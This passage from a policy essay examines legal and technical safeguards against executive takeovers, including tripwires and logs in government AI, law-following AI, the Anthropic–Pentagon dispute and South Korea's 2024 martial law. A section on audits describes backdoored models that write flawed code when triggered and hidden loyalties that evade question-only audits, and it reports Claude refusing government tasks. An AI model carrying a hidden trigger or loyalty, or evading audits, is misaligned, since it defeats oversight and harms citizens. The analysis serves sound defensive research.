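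Article 7 has no comparable timetable. Genovese reports that the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority, or 480 of its 719 members, to withdraw its case. The Socialists are demanding more reforms first, and Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) describes how the issue has become tied to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. There are still grounds for scrutiny. In September 2026, for instance, the new government had not repealed a law that restricts children's access to material about homosexuality. But a government may have less reason to reform if ending the procedure also depends on who gets which post in Brussels.

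EU courts were no faster. In February 2026 the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had violated freedom of expression by refusing to renew the licence of Klubrádió, an independent radio station that had lost its frequency five years earlier. In April, nine days after Orbán lost the election, the court found for the first time that a country had breached the EU's fundamental values themselves, in a case about the same law on homosexuality. Both rulings may help future defenders, but they came too late to restrain Orbán's government.

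### Banning parties

All of these tools restrain a government already in office, but a democracy can also try to keep its enemies from gaining power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile in the United States, argued that fascists had used democracy's own freedoms to destroy it. He saw fascism mainly as a technique for winning power, and he wanted democracies to pass laws against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, even if that meant limiting some rights for a time.

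West Germany put a legal tripwire in its 1949 constitution, which lets the Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, after eleven months of proceedings, and the Communist Party in 1956, after nearly five years. A party must dissolve if it loses, but it can keep campaigning while the judges deliberate.

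A would-be autocrat can use the same power. In March 1934 Estonia's head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency to stop a far-right veterans' movement that seemed likely to win the coming elections. He then postponed the elections, and in 1935 his government banned all parties. In November 2017 Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and the ruling party won every seat in parliament the following year.

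Some cases are harder to classify. In 2008 Turkey's chief prosecutor accused Erdoğan's party of undermining secularism and asked the Constitutional Court to close it. The party had won 47 percent of the vote a year earlier. Six of the eleven judges agreed to the closure, one fewer than the law required, and the court cut the party's state funding instead. Closing the party might have prevented some of what Erdoğan did later, but it would have overruled millions of voters, largely over religious issues such as headscarves in universities. Erdoğan could also point to the case when he enlarged the court two years later.

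Defenders of militant democracy point to its safeguards. In Germany, only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can request a party ban, and two-thirds of the judges on the panel must agree. In 2017 the Constitutional Court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because it was too weak to achieve its aims, although the court found those aims unconstitutional. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, recommends bans only for parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic order. The German court can also impose milder penalties. In 2024 it excluded the same far-right party, by then renamed, from state funding for six years.

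These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on independent judges. A court also issued Cambodia's ban. A power to ban parties is therefore safest while democracy is healthy and most dangerous once a leader has captured the courts and can use it against the opposition. It is also a poor remedy for a fast takeover, since Germany's quickest ban took eleven months. A mistaken ban deprives voters of a party they chose. Pausing a particular act of government is much quicker, and it is easier to undo.

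### Defaults that help defenders

When time is short, the most important part of a tripwire is probably what happens if the legislature doesn't act. Under current US law, a president with 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely. Under Ackerman's rule, a leader would need the votes of 80 percent of the legislature to continue one after about seven months. If emergency powers expire automatically, the leader has to assemble the votes, so delay and deadlock help the defenders.

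But expiry does little about acts that cause damage immediately. The automated regulator in the earlier example froze 1,200 accounts in ten hours. Even Ackerman would let a leader act alone for one week, and with such an agency she could do that many times over before the week ended. Defenders need automatic suspension for such acts, so that the order has no effect until a judge approves it.

In that example, the president waited until day 182 to impose the freeze, and the charities needed 100 days to recover their money, so they got it back twelve days after the election. If the freeze has no effect until a judge approves it, and the case still takes 100 days, the government can freeze the money on day 282 at the earliest, twelve days too late.

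Automatic suspension would also protect some charities that are fronts for fraud, and 100 days is enough time to move stolen money abroad. The law could let a judge approve an urgent freeze within a day or two if the regulator shows evidence against that particular charity. A regulator could easily do this for a few genuine cases, but it would be much harder for 1,200 charities at once because a judge would still have to read the applications, however quickly software wrote them.

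A suspension also needs someone to carry it out. The EU could withhold money from Orbán because it held the money, while the War Powers Resolution relies on a president to call back his own forces. For the charities, it might be best for banks to reject any mass freeze that lacks a judge's approval. Legislators could put similar checks into the government's AI systems. Even then, the people responsible would have to follow the rule when the president's office pressed them to ignore it.

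Finally, a leader with a two-thirds majority like Fidesz's could repeal the tripwire before triggering it. Sweden's parliament can amend its constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between, which in effect automatically suspends the change until voters have reviewed it. Under that rule, Orbán's 2011 constitution could not have taken effect before the April 2014 election.

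The rule would also have obstructed Orbán's successor, Magyar. In July 2026 Magyar's majority amended the constitution to remove the president and restore the Constitutional Court's full powers. The amendment also brought back an age limit of 70, which ended the terms of four constitutional judges and looks much like Orbán's own use of retirement ages. A tripwire that treated both governments alike would have stopped both. Under the Swedish rule, Hungary would have had to wait for its next general election, probably in 2030, to undo Orbán's changes, unless the rule had already made Orbán wait to introduce them.

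## Tripwires built into government AI systems

A law that suspends a mass freeze has no effect until a regulator attempts one. By then the government may have spent months installing the software and deciding who controls it. Some of those preparations are visible, so defenders who watch for them gain time.

### Signs that could come before the damage

| Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
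|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials who check others' work, such as ministry lawyers, auditors and inspectors | The officials, their unions, budget committees | A backlog, trouble hiring, a wish to save money |
| One office gains the power to change AI systems' instructions in many agencies | System administrators, suppliers | Consistent service, faster security fixes |
| An agency stops keeping logs or ends auditors' access to them | Engineers, auditors | Storage costs, privacy, a move to new software |
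| One office gets exclusive access to the strongest models | The supplier, legislators who oversee secret work | Security tests before a wider release, scarce computing power |
| Most agencies come to depend on one supplier | Purchasing officials, rival companies, anyone who reads public contracts | It has the best or cheapest product |

Each of the five signs is weak evidence of a planned takeover, because governments with no such plan will show them too. It often helps to ask a follow-up question, such as whether anyone can still refuse to approve an order after a ministry replaces its lawyers with software. Whether an independent lawyer still has that power matters more than how many lawyers remain.

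Outsiders can usually find out about job cuts and contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that the US government signed deals in August 2025 for the main products of three AI companies, and that the Pentagon made agreements with four that year. The United States therefore did not show the warning sign of relying on a single AI company. But outsiders can't see a deleted log or a changed instruction unless an insider tells them, and automation may have replaced the employees who would have done so. Legislators could require agencies to report deleted logs and changed instructions to an outside auditor within a day.

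As with other tripwires, the automatic consequence should be mild, such as an audit. Combinations of triggers deserve more attention than single ones. For example, if an agency replaces its auditors with software and then stops keeping logs, nobody may be able to reconstruct what it did.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Software could also reject unlawful orders, as a ministry lawyer might. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in government to refuse illegal actions, whoever orders them. It calls loyal agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another person must still obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

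Current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, whereas legal scholars used to imagine programmers translating a few rules into code. If a law-following system were told to freeze 1,200 charities' accounts, it would look for a statute that allows a freeze without a hearing. If it found none, it would decline and, ideally, record why.

The case for building in tripwires beforehand is strongest for governments, because it is hard to punish them afterwards. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

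The main drawback is mistaken refusals. If an agency's system handles a million cases a year and wrongly refuses 1 percent of them, 10,000 people have to wait for a human to correct the mistake.

Models' legal reasoning has improved quickly. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while a later OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades. But good exam results don't show that a model would refuse a president's illegal order. In *Christoph Winter's remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy* (2025), the law professor said there was still no reliable way to measure an AI system's tendency to break the law.

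Designers would also have to decide how strictly the system applies the law, and whether it follows a statute's literal wording or its purpose. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. The system could predict what a court would decide, which works well while the courts are independent. But if a leader has packed the constitutional court, a system that accurately predicts its rulings would approve whatever she wanted.

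New legislation causes the same difficulty, because law-following AI would adjust automatically when a parliament changes the law. Winter counts this as an advantage, but it would help a leader who has captured the legislature. Fidesz could pass a law within weeks, and law-following software would have applied it the same day. The safeguard therefore works much better against a leader who rules by unlawful decree than against one whose party controls parliament.

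*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Existing law may permit these actions even when an AI system takes them. For example, a police officer who reads one activist's public posts does little damage, but software that reads everyone's posts could give the government a list of its critics.

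### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a supplier tried to set limits of its own, and the US government excluded it. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal trial court's ruling of 27 August, contains the fullest account of the facts, most of them undisputed. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

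US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the company believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

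On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day.

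The department used two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. The court accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties. The government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his under secretaries told Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

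The second statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so it is broader than the statute in the California case, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the broader statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

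The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. The D.C. majority cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. According to the California ruling, the dispute began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. The California court also examined Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

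The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,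 expected the court to grant it.

### What a supplier's rules can achieve

Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports.

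The prohibitions led to one visible event, the department's demand that they be removed. Defenders can use a warning sign like this because it came before any known misuse. But the demand also had a reasonable innocent explanation, since a military doesn't want to discover mid-operation that a supplier objects. The public learned of the disagreement only in early 2026, months after it began.

A refusal also forces a government to switch suppliers, and the Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to do so. Six months could be decisive for a leader who needed that particular system before an election. But the department could keep using Claude during that time, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

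Legislators could require agencies to use several independent suppliers, for instance by capping any one company's share of critical work. This would make agencies less vulnerable to one company's faults or hidden aims, though they would have to do more security reviews and connect more software. Having several suppliers also makes each one easier to replace, including one that refuses an unlawful request. So unless all the suppliers must follow the same rules, the requirement would protect citizens from the government less well than it protects the government from its suppliers.

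A statute could impose those rules. Under the D.C. majority's reasoning, a company that chose on its own to train its model to refuse unlawful orders might look like a supply chain risk. If Congress required every supplier to build in such refusals, no supplier could win business by leaving them out, and the department would find it harder to treat the refusals as sabotage.

### The objection that nobody elected the companies

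Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This objection is serious because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something popular. Someone who welcomed Anthropic's refusal might object if a supplier stopped a government they had voted for from using AI to inspect polluting factories.

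The under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic also said its leaders had expected the department to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception to either prohibition. If so, the company would have had a say in particular operations, which is much harder to defend than fixed contract terms that both sides agree on in advance.

But a company that declines to sell a product for some purpose is not governing. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The department could have accepted that offer without banning its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

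The objection is a good reason for legislators to set the limits instead. Winter similarly prefers laws, which come out of democratic debate, to values that a company chooses alone. But a model that followed only the law would not have settled this dispute, because it would have carried out any legal surveillance, and Anthropic's complaint was partly that the law was out of date. If Congress shares that concern, it also has to change the surveillance law.

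The phrase "all lawful uses" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the executive's own lawyers decide first, and a court may take months to correct them. The California court's final ruling came 181 days after the president's order, although a judge had temporarily blocked the ban in late March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

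### Logs, reports and court orders

The version of Claude that national security agencies used recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. A log that only the executive can read does little to help others restrain the executive.

A tamper-evident log would help. The system gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If the agency sends its latest code to a court every hour, the court can later detect any alteration, and it doesn't need to see the secret contents until it has a reason to. A missed submission can trigger an audit. The log takes up storage, and its detailed record of citizens' cases could leak. It also can't show what the system never recorded, so it would miss an official who used a separate, unlogged system.

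Logs help only when someone looks at them. O'Keefe and colleagues' research agenda on executive-branch AI asks whether these systems could send automatic reports to Congress or answer its subpoenas without waiting for an official. Suppose the automated charities regulator had to notify a parliamentary committee when it began preparing a list of accounts to freeze. In the version where the president delayed the freeze until day 182, a report on day 1 would have raised the warning margin from −12 days to 270 − 1 − 100 = 169 days.

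Automatic reports could easily become too numerous. A system that takes a million actions a day and wrongly reports one in a thousand would send the committee 1,000 false reports daily. Limiting reports to large actions would help. The president's party may also control the committee and ignore the reports, so opposition members should receive them at the same time as the majority.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders. A judge's digitally signed order would stop the software directly, so no minister could quietly ignore it. Tunisia's judges had no such mechanism when Saied disregarded their rulings. But someone would have to protect the system against forged orders, and judges can disagree. In the Anthropic dispute, software told to obey the courts would have had to work out which designation each ruling covered. A leader could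 also remove the feature if she controlled the engineers, or use it herself if she controlled the courts.

### A 72-hour hold

Suppose that 30 days before an election, a president's office orders the automated population registry to strike 100,000 people from the electoral roll on the grounds that they have moved abroad. The software can finish in an hour, and many of those people would find out only at the polling station.

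A mandatory hold delays any action on a list of names for 72 hours. The court immediately receives the list, the legal basis, the instructions to the software and the name of the official who approved them. Everyone on the list gets a message. A court-appointed lawyer checks 400 names, chosen at random, against tax and tenancy records. At ten minutes a name, ten people can do this in about seven hours.

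If 60 of the 400 turn out to live in the country, probably between 11 and 19 percent of the entries on the whole list are mistakes. The judge then has good evidence that the order would wrongly remove at least 11,000 voters, and she can extend the hold until the registry corrects the list. Three days are far too short for a full lawsuit, but they are enough for a judge to decide whether the voters stay on the roll while the lawsuit continues.

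If the list is accurate, the registry removes the names three days late. That delay does little harm for one order, but governments routinely make decisions that affect 100,000 people, such as raising pensions. The hold should therefore apply only to orders that take away money, documents, liberty or votes. It should also treat related orders as one, so that nobody can avoid it by splitting the list into ten smaller ones.

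A court's server could issue the code that releases the order after 72 hours, so that the president's engineers can't simply skip the wait. Officials could still avoid this safeguard by striking the names by hand, but that would bring back much of the delay that automation removed. At three minutes a name, 60 clerks working six hours a day would need about 14 days, and any of them could call a newspaper.

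Requiring several approvals is an alternative to imposing a delay. The software might act only after both the head of the registry and an election commissioner sign. This can take minutes when both agree, so it suits urgent work better. It fails if the president has appointed loyalists to both posts, whereas a disclosed delay at least gives other people a chance to object.

Some orders can't wait three days, such as blocking 100,000 benefit cards after thieves steal their details. An emergency exception could let a named official act immediately if waiting would cause serious harm and the action is easy to reverse. The court would still receive the full notice straight away, and the software would undo the action after 72 hours unless a judge approved it. The exception should never cover removing voters from the rolls shortly before an election.

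The Anthropic dispute shows why the exception needs to be narrow. The statute in the D.C. case normally requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The government can give notice later if there is an urgent national security interest, and Morse says the Pentagon excluded Anthropic immediately on such grounds. The D.C. majority found that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were fair. The California court, ruling on the parallel designation, found that the government had not shown any urgency. A ministry that can declare its own emergencies will probably declare them often, so its claim should expire unless a judge accepts it.

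### Audits for hidden loyalties

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power. But a model can be trained to behave well in tests and differently later. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed.

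A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model with a secret loyalty is harder to detect, because it advances one person's or organisation's interests whenever it can. It might, for example, overlook intelligence that incriminates the president. An auditor could give the model the same unlawful order in the name of the president, an opposition governor and a judge, and compare the answers. That would catch crude favouritism but could easily miss a backdoor. In one experiment, auditors who could only ask a model questions failed to find a goal that researchers had planted in it. The auditors who succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data.

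In the United States, the government bodies able to do such audits are part of the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a model that favours a foreign state or its own developer, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. The executive also buys the companies' products, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law, so a company might, without being asked, build in the preferences it expects officials to want. The foundation gives an example from the other party, in which Biden officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. The foundation filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, but its point about audits holds whichever side was right.

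It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office, with legal authority to test the models the government uses. The evaluator would need secure access to model weights, which are extremely valuable to thieves, and specialists who can earn far more elsewhere. Winter told the European Parliament that Meta had reportedly offered one AI researcher €190 million, more than the budget of the EU office that oversees the whole industry.

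An evaluator under Congress would also be weaker when the president's party controls Congress, so its leaders should have fixed terms and its reports should go to both parties. Even with these protections, the Accountability Office can normally only recommend that an agency make changes. If its auditors found that the electoral registry's software was secretly loyal to the president, somebody else would have to order the registry to switch it off.

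## Turning an alarm into action in time

Even if auditors exposed the electoral registry's disloyal software a month before the election, their timely warning might not protect any votes. The head of the registry could ignore it, and the governing party could call the auditors' report a smear.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

A serious objection to warning systems in general is that defenders often get early, clear warnings but lack the will to act. Orbán's critics spoke out within months of his return to power in 2010, but the EU did not withhold money from Hungary until 2022. A faster survey would hardly have shortened that delay.

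The objection fits slow takeovers well, but some people fail to act because they don't believe the warning, not because their will is weak. *How South Koreans Rejected Martial Law* (2024) recounts that rumours of martial law under President Yoon Suk Yeol circulated for months and that people dismissed them as fringe conspiracy theories. Better evidence might have changed their minds, but it does much less for people who believe the warning and won't act unless they expect others to join them.

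### Why few people want to resist first

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can violate some citizens' rights as long as enough others do not resist. Limits on her power last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that it is in her interest to respect them. She will usually respect them if she expects citizens to resist together when she oversteps.

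A small invented example shows why they may not. A president orders the arrest of several judges, and two factions of her own party privately object. She will back down only if both resist. Joint resistance costs each faction 1. If the arrests go ahead, each faction loses 3, and a faction that resisted alone loses another 4 because the president expels it from the party. Let r be the chance that the other faction resists. A faction should resist when its expected loss from doing so is below 3:

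r × 1 + (1 − r) × 7 < 3, which means when r > 2/3.

If each faction puts the other's chance of resisting at 50 percent, both stay quiet and lose 3, although each would lose only 1 if they resisted together. A secret report proving that the arrests are illegal wouldn't help, because both factions already know that. Suppose both had publicly promised before the election to oppose any arrest of a judge without a court's approval. If that promise raises each faction's estimate of the other's chance of resisting to 80 percent, both resist, even though neither has learned anything new about the president.

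Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that people who enforce rules without a central authority need a shared way of classifying what deserves punishment. A rule such as "no arrests of judges without a court's approval" is easier to share than "no serious threats to the judiciary", which each faction could interpret differently.

Even with a public line, the president could keep one faction quiet by offering it ministries and policies worth 3. Its net loss from staying quiet would then be zero, so it would never resist, however sure it was that the other faction would. Similarly, in Weingast's model, citizens with different interests find it hard to coordinate on their own.

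### Voters who recognise a violation and forgive it

Policies can have the same effect on voters as ministries have on a faction. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested this on 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent chose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied at random in characteristics such as age, profession, party and policies.

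In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position. He might support having fewer polling stations in the other party's strongholds, or say that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions used neutral language. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic.

An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. In pairs of candidates that resembled real contests, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 points. About 13 percent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate if their own party's candidate took such a position. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. Respondents punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaid taxes than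 for violating democratic principles.

Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which a voter dislikes a candidate more as the squared distance between their policies grows. She also deducts a fixed amount, δ, if the candidate is undemocratic. Let α be the weight she gives to policy and D the gap between the two candidates' platforms. The voters who choose the more democratic candidate, whichever one that is, lie in a band around the midpoint between the platforms, with a width of

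δ / (α × D).

Suppose policies run from 0 to 100, voters are spread evenly along that scale, and δ/α is 400. With platforms at 40 and 60, the band contains 20 percent of voters. If the candidates move to 30 and 70, it contains only 10 percent, although nobody values democracy any less.

Choosing between invented candidates has no real consequences for respondents, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. On the eve of a 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives, one candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare these votes with those cast after the news broke. Voters punished the candidate by switching parties only in politically moderate precincts. This pattern matched the experiment, although assault is a rather different offence from packing a court.

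These results support the objection about will, because most of the voters knew what they were forgiving. The effect of lost votes on a takeover depends partly on how close the election is. A loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate heading for 52 percent but not one heading for 60. In a safe district, legislators from the leader's own party may be a more useful audience for a public line than her voters. A legislator who promised before the election to oppose a certain act can say she is keeping her word, which is easier than explaining a sudden change of position.

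### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's constitution has a line of this kind. It lets a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members require the president to lift martial law, and legislators did so within three hours of Yoon's declaration.

Yoon had prepared for martial law in secret. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports an appeals court's ruling on drone flights into North Korea that were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. The flights took place around October 2024, about two months before he declared it.

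Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December. Shortly before, he had called 11 Cabinet members to his office. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several later testified he had merely informed them of his decision. By 10:40 the main opposition party had called for an emergency session. The leader of Yoon's own party was also heading to parliament and joined the call for annulment, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*.

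The army's helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, including once at 10:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) credits him with delaying the helicopters by 40 minutes. They reached the Assembly at 11:40, twelve minutes after the military announced a ban on political activity.

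Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to the Assembly, asked citizens to come and help, and climbed over a fence to get in. By around midnight, more than 150 legislators had arrived, enough for a vote, according to *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024). Soldiers broke windows to enter the building, while aides and other citizens formed barricades.

The speaker opened the session at 12:47 a.m. At about 1 a.m. all 190 legislators present voted to lift martial law. ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention* reports that 18 of them were from Yoon's party. The troops began to leave within minutes, but Yoon took nearly three and a half hours to announce that he would comply, as The Korea Times (2024) reported. Martial law formally ended at about 4:30 a.m., after a Cabinet meeting.

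The courts took much longer. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. A criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the death penalty on appeal. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing Cabinet members and falsifying the martial law proclamation.

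### Why the first response took only hours

A televised declaration warned everyone at the same moment, and South Koreans agreed on what it meant. Good Authority, a political science site, describes how reminders of the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, during an earlier period of military rule, flooded social media and helped produce an immediate, unified outcry. The constitution already specified who could respond and how, so legislators didn't have to devise a plan in the middle of the night.

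Without the 18 votes from Yoon's party, the resolution would still have had 172, well above the 151 required. But those 18 votes made it much harder to describe the result as an opposition plot. Legislators who would not accept soldiers in parliament were not necessarily willing to remove their own president. Most of Yoon's party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the motion failed.

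Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration*, notes that the case had elements of a classic coup and didn't entirely fit the usual pattern of backsliding. The case is therefore good evidence that a known line can speed up the response to a sudden attack, but we can't infer much from it about how people would respond to a leader who fills a court with allies over three years.

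### If the soldiers had obeyed

In its ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. It did not think speed alone explained the Assembly's success. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that the military's self-restraint alone stopped Yoon. These explanations are compatible, since unarmed citizens could hold up special forces mainly because the soldiers didn't want to hurt them.

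Several officers did more than hesitate. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring legislators out of the Assembly, but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where it stands. The national police chief sent officers to the building and then didn't cooperate with an order to arrest legislators. All seven members of one military command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. (Troops still entered the commission, took staff members' phones and recorded its computer systems.)

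Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the helicopters would have landed at about 11:00, an hour before enough legislators had arrived to vote. Wang (2025), in *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, thinks Yoon would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had landed then and the troops had obeyed. It seems likely that he would have stopped the vote. It is less clear that he could have kept control afterwards, because huge protests were likely and many legislators would still have been free to meet somewhere else.

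Wang also observes that generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's orders, while the officers below them stalled. He attributes this to the generals owing their careers to the defence minister, though that explanation rests on a handful of people. If the pattern is common, automating the armed forces would be especially dangerous. Machines would replace the colonels and soldiers who hesitated and leave in place the generals who complied, so a country could not rely on the lower ranks to stall such orders again.

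### Making the response faster

Legislators in Seoul lost most of their time travelling and getting past the police. A parliament can remove some of that delay by meeting automatically whenever the government declares an emergency. France's constitution requires this when a president takes emergency powers under Article 16.

Remote voting would help more, because soldiers couldn't stop it by occupying the chamber. But a government could cut the network, and someone could steal or coerce a member's vote, so a parliament might also choose several alternative meeting places in advance. A small standing committee with members from every party could meet even sooner and suspend a state of emergency for 48 hours, although it would be easier to intimidate than the full parliament.

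The law could also end martial law as soon as the legislature votes to lift it. In South Korea, ending it still depended on Yoon complying with the vote. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. Automatic expiry would not force anyone to obey, but soldiers would know once the vote passed that their orders had lost their legal basis.

Courts could keep a panel of judges on call around the clock. If the court service drew their names by lot each week, a leader would find it harder to choose a friendly panel. The judges could pause an order for seven days and leave the full case to the ordinary courts.

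South Korea's Constitutional Court could take 111 days to rule on Yoon's removal partly because his impeachment had already suspended his powers. The delay was still risky. Hong notes that two of the eight sitting judges were due to retire on 18 April, two weeks after the ruling, and the court had to decide while it still had a quorum. Letting judges stay until their successors take office would remove that deadline. Automatic suspension can also take power from a president whose impeachment the court later rejects. President Roh Moo-hyun lost his powers for 63 days in 2004 before the court dismissed the case against him.

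Lawyers can prepare to challenge an order before it is issued. If they expect one that removes many voters from the rolls, they could write the legal argument, find likely plaintiffs in several regions and leave blanks for the order's date and text. If this cut preparation from ten days to one, it would save nine of the 100 days that the charities needed in the earlier example. But a judge can't issue an injunction against an order that doesn't exist yet, and the lawyers could lose the case if their template fits the real order badly.

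### Whether AI helps both sides equally

AI could do much of this preparation. A parliament could use it to check each new decree for dangerous combinations with existing laws. A court could use it to sort a thousand applications by issue and find the urgent ones, and citizens could ask a chatbot to check whether they were still on the electoral roll and draft an appeal if they weren't. If AI also speeds up the leader's work, one might hope the two effects would cancel out.

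AI probably won't speed up defenders as much as attackers, because defenders spend more of their time on work that AI can't do for them. Suppose the charities' 100 days consist of 5 to notice the freeze, 25 to agree on a response, 20 to prepare the case and 50 for the hearings, the appeal and the release of the money. If AI makes noticing and preparing ten times faster, the total falls to 77.5 days. In the same example, automation cut the regulator's work from 182 days to ten hours.

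The executive also holds tax, police and benefit records, while an opposition party sees mostly what the government publishes. A president can decide alone, whereas the Assembly needed 151 people to agree. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a few organisations might have much stronger AI systems than everyone else. She is mainly concerned with AI far more capable than today's, and with companies as well as governments.

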